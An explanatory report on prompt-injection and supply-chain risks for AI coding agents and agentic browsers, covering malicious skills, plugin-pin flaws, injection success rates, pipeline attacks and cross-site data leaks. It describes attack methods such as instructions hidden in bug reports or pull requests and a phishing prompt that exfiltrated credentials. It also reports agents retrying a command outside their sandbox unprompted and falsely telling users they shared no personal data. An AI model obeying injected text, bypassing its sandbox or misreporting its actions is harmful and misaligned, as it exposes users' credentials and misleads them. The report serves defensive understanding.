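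Anthropic responded with a security warning to the attacks that affected Claude Code. Whether a warning shifts responsibility to the user is disputed. Marzouk advises users to open only trusted projects, connect only to trusted MCP servers, and keep watching those servers for changes. Opening only trusted projects is hard in practice, because even a respectable project contains text from many people, and Marzouk notes that even a file name can carry an instruction to the model.

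### Two risks in every plugin

Users also choose to extend agent tools with skills and plugins. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of work. A plugin is an installable package that can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers. Users find both in marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each item. *Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, a company that sells protection for such add-ons, describes them as effectively applications. A plugin has the agent's permissions by default, so a malicious one can use them without bypassing any further barrier.

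Anthropic distinguishes two risks in anything external that an agent uses. Its code may do harm when it runs, and the content it supplies to the model may contain instructions, which is called prompt injection. The usual audit of a dependency, which involves locking its version, verifying its signature and reading its source code, addresses the first risk but largely misses the second. For example, a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and then load a README file (a project's introductory page) in which a stranger has hidden instructions. The audit could not have covered the README, which may not have existed yet.

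Skills make the two risks hard to separate. A reviewer can be suspicious of any text in an ordinary software package that tries to direct the agent, but skills are meant to direct the agent. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* examines a case in which a marketplace skill influences which packages Claude Code installs. Managing dependencies is a normal job for a skill, so if the harmful code is only in the package it selects, an audit of the skill's own scripts would find nothing wrong.

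*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed a large number of malicious skills on ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. The skills' instructions led agents to download a program and run it with their users' access. The program stole browser credentials, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the contents of the computer's password store. Trent adds that conventional scanners often miss harmful instructions written in ordinary prose.

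Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary widely with what researchers count. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4 per cent of skills had at least one critical issue and more than a third had some flaw. In a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills, researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16 per cent, and a single attacker was behind more than half of those. The two results are compatible because Snyk's critical issues include exposed secrets, which may result from carelessness, while the second figure includes only skills that researchers could confirm were malicious, and so is probably too low.

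Even a small share of malicious skills can do a lot of damage if those skills are popular. AIR says that a malicious skill it built as a test spread until the company controlled more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through a takeover of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These are the company's own counts, and it has a commercial interest in the danger being large. The second case is still a useful warning about marketplaces, because the users had chosen skills that were harmless at the time, and more care at installation would not have helped them.

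Removing a malicious package may not end the problem. According to Trent, malware from a family called Shai-Hulud has added startup hooks to Claude Code's settings and automatic tasks to Visual Studio Code's, so that the attacker's code runs whenever a session starts or a folder opens. Because these settings are outside the package, they can survive its removal. Anyone cleaning up after such an infection has to inspect the agent's configuration as well as the installed packages.

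### Local and remote tools

An MCP server can run on the user's computer or on someone else's, and Anthropic considers the difference more important than it seems. The user can read a local server's code and pin its version so that it cannot change without her knowledge. The operator of a remote server can change what it does at any time after she has approved it, and she may get no sign of the change.

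Remote servers have the advantage that their code does not run on the user's machine. A malicious one has to work through the text it returns and the data the agent sends to it, whereas a malicious local server is a program on her computer and can act without involving the model. A local server therefore has more access, but with a remote one the user is less certain about what she has approved. Neither type protects against prompt injection through the content a server passes on.

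Anthropic's Cowork product illustrates the first half of this trade-off. Anthropic originally ran local MCP servers inside Cowork's virtual machine, but later moved them onto the user's own system. Inside the virtual machine, the servers were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine updated, and some had to communicate with databases or other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats a local MCP server like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

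For remote services, Anthropic relies on ongoing review of the connectors in its own directory. It advises users to treat any connector outside the directory as untrusted and to test it first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm. Such a test would catch a tool that is malicious from the start, but not one that becomes malicious later.

### When the pin does not hold

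Pinning is the standard defense against plugins changing after review. A marketplace records the reviewed version's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. The agent tool should then install only that snapshot, even if an attacker later takes over the plugin's repository.

In September 2026 AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in this mechanism. Four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the tool install different code while it still reported that it had installed the pinned version. That code ran with the user's access. The failure was in the last step, on the user's machine, so it could happen even if the marketplace and the review were sound.

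An attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account and a change in the repository's ownership as ways this could happen. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the attacker could then replace a plugin that had been harmless for months, and the user would not have to do anything more.

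*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a short fix in which the tool must compare the code it actually fetched with the pin and stop if they do not match. Claude Code has done this since version 2.1.179 and Codex since version 0.146.0. Some tools affected by Plugin4Shell or the Git flaws had no fix when the researchers published their findings.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier report of 925 hijacked skills, also a supply-chain problem. Plugin4Shell was new in that it defeated the precaution the industry had adopted against such hijackings, and in that four separate products had the same flaw. AIR is right that a marketplace could not fully solve the problem, since only the tool on the user's machine can confirm what has arrived there.

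The vendors told users little about the fixes. OpenAI's changelog for Codex mentions the new check, but Digital Matters found nothing about the fix in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, which came out in June, three months before the disclosure. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had issued an advisory. An organisation that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly.

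KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported in November 2026 that GitHub lets administrators require Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers to come through plugins. A hook in a stranger's repository is a much smaller threat if the tool accepts hooks only from plugins that the organisation has chosen. The setting also concentrates trust in the plugins and the code that installs them, so checking a pin properly becomes more important. A correct pin guarantees only that the plugin is the one somebody reviewed. If the reviewer missed a harmful instruction in a skill, every user receives it. If the plugin connects to a remote server, the pin does not cover what the server will send.

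## How can text written by a stranger direct the agent?

Pinning a plugin or refusing an unfamiliar project does not protect against text that reaches the agent while it works. In the job from the first section, a developer asks her agent to fix a failing test, and the agent opens the bug report that describes the failure. Anyone with a GitHub account could have written that report. Suppose it describes the bug correctly and then adds, as a project maintainer might, that the fix also requires changing the login code. Once the report is in the context, the model may treat the added sentence as part of the job and request the edit, which the harness then makes with the developer's access.

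Indirect prompt injection requires no malicious code or programming error. Findy, a Japanese technology company, gives the example of an agent that reviews pull requests. An attacker ends a pull request's description with a sentence, phrased as guidance for reviewers, that instructs the agent to approve the change and report nothing. The attacker only needs a text field that anyone can edit. The instruction could also be placed in a README, a package's release notes, a documentation page or a tool's reply. Agents are often meant to follow advice in such text, so the model has to judge whether each piece of advice serves the user's purpose, and an attacker can write advice that seems to.

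### What labels can and cannot do

Labelling outside text as data makes attacks harder, because a blunt command in the middle of a file looks out of place to a model that has learned where commands normally come from. But unlike a placeholder in a prepared SQL statement, which keeps the database from running input as code, a label only gives the model more information to consider. The model can still follow an instruction in the text if it fits the task well enough.

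The security vendor Reco tested Anthropic's Fable model as an agent for customer records. The system prompt instructed the model to treat the contents of a record as passive data, never follow instructions in them, and flag any it found. Reco hid a fake internal note in one record, directing the agent to look up a different company's deals. The model ran the query and presented it to the user as a helpful check before the next step. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that an explicit, correctly worded label can fail even with a recent model.

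Harnesses can also inspect text before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a detector that checks web pages, files and tool results for attempts to redirect the model, and adds a warning to the context when it finds one. The warning is also a kind of label, so it works only if the model acts on it.

Filters and training have greatly lowered the success rate of attacks, so Findy's conclusion that filtering does not work is too strong. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, which draws on 142 studies, finds that most of the defences proposed for coding agents rely on the model's judgement. Researchers can measure how often that judgement fails.

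### One attempt and a hundred

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instructions. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker changes the text in response to earlier failures, the success rate was about 5 to 6 per cent.

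Simple probability gives a different figure. If every attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. Rounding alone could explain the gap. A true rate of 0.055 per cent also rounds to 0.1, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 5.4 per cent of the time.

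However, attempts are unlikely to be independent. The model may nearly always recognise some scenarios, while others exploit a weakness it has every time. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success in 6 per cent of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is then 0.12 per cent after one attempt and only 5.2 per cent after 100, because most of the extra attempts go into scenarios that cannot succeed. Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures makes better attempts later.

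Results for an older model show that this matters in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100, a difference far too large to come from rounding. The attacker's chances rose steeply with repeated attempts, but more than a third of the targets withstood all 100.

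The relevant success rate for a developer depends on how the attacker reaches her agent. Someone who can keep posting to a public project gets many attempts at the same agent, so the 100-attempt rate is the better guide. An attacker who plants a sentence in a popular README gets perhaps one attempt at each agent but reaches many agents. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack would succeed against about ten of 10,000 agents.

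### Newer models

The table lists published results for Claude models, which dominate the evidence here mainly because Anthropic publishes more of these figures than most developers. The rows come from several tests, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
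| | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| | Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| | Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% |
| | Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% |
| | Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting, according to the February figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's documentation. The model resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface. Added safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, so an attacker who made that many attempts was still more likely to succeed than fail.

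Digital Applied (2026) reports the June coding figures, also from Anthropic's documentation. Opus 4.8 appears easier to attack in these figures than Opus 4.6 did in February, probably because the attacks had improved. A rate of zero describes a model's performance against the attacks of that month, and attackers keep working after the test ends.

Within each test, the attack success rate is trending downward. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* shows that the rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. These results are compatible with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, since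 the rate can keep falling without reaching zero.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Most of these figures are for models, but a user runs a whole product, whose harness may add its own checks. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested Claude Code and Codex on the same 72 indirect injection scenarios. It ran each scenario ten times, so each model faced 720 attempts in each mode. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials.

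| Product and model | Permission mode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode (a classifier checks actions) | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review (an automated check) | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The automated check cut successful attacks on Codex from about 137 to about 42, but the test could hardly detect a difference for Claude Code. If the 0.09 per cent average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly every attack themselves, leaving auto mode almost nothing to block. The result is strong evidence that the models resist these attacks, but rather weak evidence that auto mode is effective.

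If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But ten runs of one scenario have a lot in common. The most cautious approach is to count each scenario only once, which raises the upper bound to about 4 per cent.

The test has several limits as a comparison of the two companies. Anthropic paid for it and published the results, although Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. The attacks had been tuned against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that was not tested. Such attacks might work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive, but Anthropic may have trained its newer models on attacks that had fooled Opus 4.7. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in each company's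 own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

The result is also limited because the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study one product and keep revising the attack. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an attack tailored to Opus 5 in auto mode later succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the zero result does not extend to every attack.

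### When the user pastes the instructions

An attacker can also get the user to deliver the text. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The email looked like ordinary collaboration and the prompt looked like routine setup steps, but it included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the runs.

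This is direct prompt injection, because the attacker's words arrive as the user's own request. The rate of 24 in 25 measures how reliably one well-made prompt worked, not how often such phishing succeeds. It is still much higher than the rates for indirect injection.

Many defences compare an agent's action with what the user asked for. If the user asked the agent to "fix the failing test" and a bug report leads it to send out a key, a detector can notice the mismatch. In the phishing exercise, as far as the software could tell, the user had asked for the key to be sent, so better detection of mismatches would not help.

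Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. This seems a little generous to the model, since a careful contractor might well ask why setup involves sending cloud keys to a stranger. But relying on the model to ask is also difficult, because developers do move credentials around for legitimate reasons and the model cannot easily check an explanation. Anthropic's September system card found that Mythos 5.1, though resistant to indirect injection, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

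Anthropic names two protections that work regardless of who made the request. Egress control could have blocked the transfer, and limits on file access could have kept the credentials out of reach. Auto mode's classifier is now supposed to refuse to send code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command herself. This rule is less dependable than a network block because the classifier has to recognise the transfer.

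After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so investigating the direct injection had created a possible indirect one. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Injections that outlast the session

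In the simplest case, an injection lasts as long as the context that contains it. When the developer closes the session, the bug report drops out of the context and the next job starts without it. But agent tools increasingly carry text from one session to the next. Anthropic lists product memory, project instruction files, folders shared with the agent, and the saved state of scheduled or long-running agents as examples. If injected text gets into any of these, the harness loads it again each time the agent starts.

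Suppose the agent reads the stranger's bug report on Monday and records in its project notes that every fix requires a change to the login code. On Tuesday the developer asks for something unrelated. The bug report is no longer in the context, but the note is, and it looks like something the agent learned about the project. The note would remain even if the maintainers deleted the report. Persistent memory therefore means an attacker needs to succeed only once, rather than in every session.

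The note also no longer shows where its text came from. On Monday the harness could at least label the text as a tool result from a public website, but by Tuesday the text comes from the agent's own memory, which the model has good reason to trust. Something similar can happen within one session when an agent delegates reading to a second agent, or sub-agent. Anthropic sees a benefit in this arrangement, because the sub-agent can return a few structured facts and keep the raw text away from the main agent. But the main agent may trust the summary more than it would have trusted the web page, even though the same stranger could have influenced both.

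Anthropic expects that tools will need to check saved text for injections at the start of each session. This would be worthwhile, but the tool has less information at that point than when the text first arrived, unless it recorded where each note came from. Success rates per attempt do not measure how long an injection continues to work.

### Agents in build pipelines

So far the developer has been at her keyboard, where she might notice an odd change. Many projects also run agents in their build pipelines, on temporary machines called runners, where they might sort new issues or review pull requests. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that the same coding agent can work under close supervision in one setting and unattended in another, so one can learn little about the risk from the product's name.

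A pipeline is particularly exposed to injection. On a public project, any stranger can open an issue, and the agent may start reading it automatically. The runner often holds a GitHub token and a model API key because the job needs them. Nobody is present to answer a trust or permission prompt, so the harness has to rely on a decision that somebody made earlier.

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed at the security conference Black Hat that a single malicious GitHub issue could be enough to begin an attack. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found serious flaws in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Codex as they ran with default settings in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. The vendors made changes in response before the findings became widely known, at least in their own products or repositories.

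In Claude Code, a GitHub issue containing injected instructions could cause code to run on the runner, which let an attacker read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches while Novee was reporting its findings. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a later flaw that could let data out through Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models. This later flaw is the one in the public catalogue. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages treated the entire site as approved, including pages that an attacker controlled. Requests to those pages could carry information out, and they needed no permission even if the project's maintainers had restricted the agent's tools.

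INCIBE lists the flaw as medium severity, and GitLab gives version 2.1.163 as the fix. According to Anthropic's advisory, an attacker needed a way to put untrusted content into Claude Code's context. That requirement is a real but modest obstacle on a developer's laptop. In a pipeline that reads public issues, anyone with a GitHub account can meet it by posting an issue.

Google rated two flaws in Gemini CLI together at 10.0, the highest possible severity. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, says that the tool automatically trusted the project folder when it ran unattended, so it loaded settings from whatever the folder contained. In a pipeline, that could be a stranger's pull request. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* adds that harmful settings could take effect before the sandbox had started. The second flaw was that,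 in a mode that approves actions automatically, the tool ignored the details of the maintainer's list of allowed commands, so allowing one harmless command let the agent run any command.

Version 0.39.1 fixed both. Gemini CLI now respects the list of commands in that mode, and it loads a project's settings only if the maintainer has explicitly marked the folder as trusted. Google was right to accept that the change would break some existing pipelines, because applying it only to new users would have left existing users exposed. However, there is still no person present to review each pull request as the agent runs, so the maintainer has to decide in advance for all future ones. A maintainer who marks the folder as trusted just to get a broken pipeline working again may restore much of the original risk.

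The flaw in OpenAI's setup let an attacker's instructions persist from one stage of the agent's work to the next. Codex reads standing instructions from a project file called AGENTS.md, and in OpenAI's repository, an earlier stage could write to that file. An attacker who influenced that stage could leave instructions there for a later one. OpenAI separated the stages and now documents the file as an untrusted input. These changes protect OpenAI's own repository, but other projects that pass a writable folder between stages have to make the same change themselves.

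Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, aptly describes all of these as failures in handing over trust. Approval to read a website also allowed the agent to send data to it. Gemini CLI's automatic trust in a folder might be harmless when only colleagues can change the files, but it also applied to files from strangers. Codex's second stage took its standing instructions from a file that the first stage could alter. In each case, a model that resisted injection better would have made the attack harder, but the harness let the injected text influence far more than the job required.

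Underhill recommends giving pipeline agents as few permissions as possible and separating the stages of a job. For an agent that only sorts public issues, this could mean a token that can only add labels, though a stranger's text might still cause the agent to apply the wrong label.

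## What changes when the agent has a browser?

A browser can give an agent access to the user's online accounts as well as her files. Suppose the developer asks her agent to check its fix in the running web application. If the agent uses her everyday browser, she may also be logged in to her email, her company's GitHub and the control panel for its cloud servers. Browsers keep these sites apart with the same-origin policy, which still restricts scripts on web pages but doesn't restrict the agent.

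### The same-origin policy

A web page can run scripts in the browser of anyone who opens it. The same-origin policy stops those scripts from reading data that belongs to other sites. Without this policy, any page the developer visited could use her login to read her email.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page *w* by three parts of its address:

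*o*(*w*) = (scheme, host name, port)

The origin *o*(*w*) of a page *w* consists of a scheme, usually http or https, a host name that identifies the site, and a port number that identifies a service on the site's machine. The browser lets a script on page *w*₁ access data belonging to page *w*₂ only if *o*(*w*₁) = *o*(*w*₂). All three parts must match, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page have different origins.

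The policy does not apply to people. A user may copy a phone number from an email and paste it into a form on another site, and the browser treats this as intentional. An agent moves data in much the same way, but automatically. It reads the email, which stays in its context, and later types into the form. No script on the form's page requests data from the email site, so the browser has nothing to block. If text on that page leads the model to include a detail from the email, the page obtains data that its scripts could not have read.

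### Leaks between sites

To measure this, Wang and colleagues built imitations of ten kinds of private page, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five kinds of page where an attacker can publish text: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a page containing planted instructions. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

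The attack succeeded in 99 of 150 runs on OpenAI's Atlas browser with GPT-5.5. On Perplexity's Comet, it succeeded in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pair of sites had only three runs, too few to show whether banking data leaks more easily than email. The totals are large enough to show that these browsers had a serious problem in June 2026, though newer models may do better.

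Atlas leaked data into Google Forms in 29 of 30 runs, but into GitHub in only 12 of 30. A likely reason is that the attacker controls the whole form, and a form that asks for personal details looks normal.

Some leaks happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded a private page inside a public one, as websites often do with content from elsewhere, and had the open-source browser BrowserOS summarise the page and write the summary into a text box on it. The private data appeared in the text box every time. When BrowserOS visited the two pages separately, with no planted instructions, it leaked nothing.

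An agent can also reveal private information through the options it selects on a website. In an example from *AgentTell* (2026), a user asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union's member list and not to disclose it to any other website. Later the user asks the agent to sign them up for a community event run with several local organisations. Agents that had read the user's affiliation picked the matching registration route in 90.3 per cent of sessions, which revealed the affiliation to the event's website.

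The study covered 9,760 sessions with six models. In 18.1 per cent of sessions, the agent noted that it must not share the information, but in more than half of those it revealed the information anyway. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message falsely told the user that it had disclosed no personal information. A user who relies on the agent's own account could easily miss such a leak.

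### In the user's own browser

The possible damage depends heavily on which logins the browser holds. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an extension that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, "using your existing logins". OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes similar access for Codex to sites such as Gmail and Salesforce. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex for Chrome* that the OpenAI extension works with the user's full Chrome identity, including cookies, login tokens and any passwords that Chrome fills in.

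Inside those sessions, a website normally can't distinguish the agent's requests from the user's, so its authorisation checks don't stop the agent. The agent is again a confused deputy, now with access to every account the user is logged in to.

Extending the same-origin policy to the agent would not always help. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to her emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker. The policy would not prevent this, because the malicious email and the private ones have the same origin.

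The agent may also see more than the task involves. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. Codex has to ask each time before looking through the browsing history, and Vaughan notes that the user cannot choose to always allow it. This exception is sensible because a history can contain internal addresses and search terms from years of unrelated work.

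### In a separate profile

A browser profile has its own cookies and saved logins. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignores existing cookies. Both are simple forms of least privilege, and they work even when an injection succeeds, because the agent cannot use a session it does not have. A separate profile does not protect accounts that the user logs in to within it, and it does not isolate the rest of the computer from the agent.

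OpenAI's cloud browser is even more separate because it runs remotely. In July 2026, it could not sign in to websites or make payments, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A month later, OpenAI allowed sign-ins. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that another model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and the user then enters her password in a form that the model doing the task cannot see. The browser keeps the cookies so that she doesn't have to log in again.

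Hiding the password stops the agent from leaking it, but the agent can still act in the account. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) points out that the cloud browser now has signed-in access to users' accounts, which is what makes attacks on other AI browsers dangerous. Users want agents to do things that require an account, so browsers that start without logins tend to gain them.

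Even the July version did not fully separate private data from public pages. OpenAI suggested, for example, using it to track a package with information from a connected email account and a public tracking page. The browser needs no login for this, but the model's context still contains text from both the email and the website. Separate cookies limit which accounts the agent can act in through the browser, but the model may still pass on information from anything it has read.

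### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now have a built-in browser that the agent can use to preview a project or read documentation. OpenAI advises using Codex's built-in browser first for local previews and public pages, because it does not use the user's Chrome profile. A built-in browser usually starts with fewer logins than the user's own browser, but it is much more closely connected to the user's files, the command line and the agent.

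In October 2026 the company Forever Security published research on this kind of browser under the name EMBRACE. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, lists the three rules of ordinary browsers that it tested:

- A web page cannot run commands on the computer.
- A local file cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser can write the address bar.

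The five products were Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Their makers had relaxed the usual restrictions so that the agent could preview local projects or read what a tab displays. One of the three rules failed in each product.

Cursor broke the rule on commands because a web page could lead its agent to run a program with the developer's full access after she pressed a single key. Cursor's sandbox stopped the first attempt, but the agent then tried again outside the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attack's success depended on the model, and that Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it, without publishing an advisory or giving a version number.

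In Copilot, a page could make the address bar show another site's address, which would make a fake login page more convincing. The agent received the false address too. GitHub fixed this in version 1.1.29 on 13 October, before Forever reported it.

Opening a local file in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop could expose other files on the computer. As of 30 October 2026, Codex and VS Code had no fix, and Anthropic had not said whether Claude Desktop had one. OpenAI said it was working on a fix. Microsoft and Anthropic had declined Forever's reports, citing the trust prompt.

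Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so Cornelißen rightly calls its report advertising as well as research. The flaws are still credible, because Cursor and GitHub fixed theirs, and GitHub did so independently. The pattern also resembles IDEsaster, in which old editor features became dangerous once an agent could operate them. In EMBRACE, the makers changed a familiar component for the agent and lost protections that its users took for granted. Cornelißen advises using an ordinary browser to open unfamiliar local pages and log in to websites.

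Browser extensions can be another way for attackers to get in. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one extension could take over AI features in five products. Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, found that an extension could reach the user's computer through Claude Desktop.

### Site permissions and confirmations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all combine control over which sites the agent may use with confirmations and automated checks. The table lists the main documented controls, including those in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Some apply only to certain products or modes.

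| | OpenAI | Google (Chrome) | Anthropic (Claude in Chrome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sites | Codex and the desktop app ask before using a new site; users can keep lists of allowed and blocked sites | Software decides which sites are relevant to the task | Per-site permissions, a built-in blocklist, and lists that an organisation's administrator sets |
| Confirmation from the user | Before actions with serious effects; on certain sites the user has to watch | Before banking and medical sites, password-manager sign-ins, purchases and messages | Before entering sensitive information or granting authorisations |
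| Automated checks | Monitoring for prompt injection | A classifier for web pages and a separate model that reviews actions | Classifiers for incoming content and, in automatic mode, for actions |

Site permissions cover one site at a time, whereas the same-origin policy governs interactions between sites. A developer might reasonably let Codex use both Gmail and GitHub, but those approvals do not specify whether it may copy text from her email into a public GitHub issue. Approving GitHub also lets the agent read every page there, including pages written by strangers.

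Confirmations depend on the software recognising that an action is sensitive. Chrome checks banking and medical sites against a fixed list, which an injection cannot bypass. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause". Choosing a registration route, as in *AgentTell*, would probably not trigger a confirmation, since picking an option on a form looks harmless.

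Some of the rules are also unclear to users. Anthropic's safety guide prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data, but its permissions guide allows it with explicit approval. The permissions guide also prohibits Claude from following instructions in emails or web content, but only the model's training and the classifiers can enforce that rule.

### Limits on combining sites

Chrome's design goes further by restricting which sites the agent can combine in one task. Parker describes two sets of origins, one that the agent may only read and one on which it may also click and type. A component that receives no web content decides whether a site is relevant enough to join either set. If a page embeds material from an unrelated site, the model does not receive that material. This would prevent many of the accidental leaks that Wang and colleagues found with embedded pages.

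Reading a page can also leak data, because opening it sends its address to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can include data besides the destination and that websites commonly log it. Chrome therefore limits model-composed addresses to known, public ones.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action and none of the page's text, so an attacker cannot easily pass instructions to it. Parker acknowledges that this leaves it with less context. It could identify a banking site as irrelevant to a shopping task, but it may have trouble determining whether one sentence in an otherwise appropriate message came from a private page.

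Chrome's first version tracked only the set of sites the agent could both read and act on. In August, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still described limiting the agent to relevant sites as central to Chrome's security, but did not mention a separate read-only set. Even the full design lets the agent carry data from any site it can read to any site it can act on, so if a task needs both email and GitHub, the agent can still move data between them.

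Anthropic has had a simpler limit of this kind. In the older version of its side panel, with manual approval, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use, and the user has to approve any others. The newer panel, which Anthropic is introducing across its subscription plans, doesn't propose a list of sites. It reviews actions automatically by default and pauses when it needs the user's approval. This interrupts the user less, but a list approved before the agent read anything was harder for a web page to influence.

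Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, a system that labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent writes a summary, the summary inherits the labels of its source material. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user.

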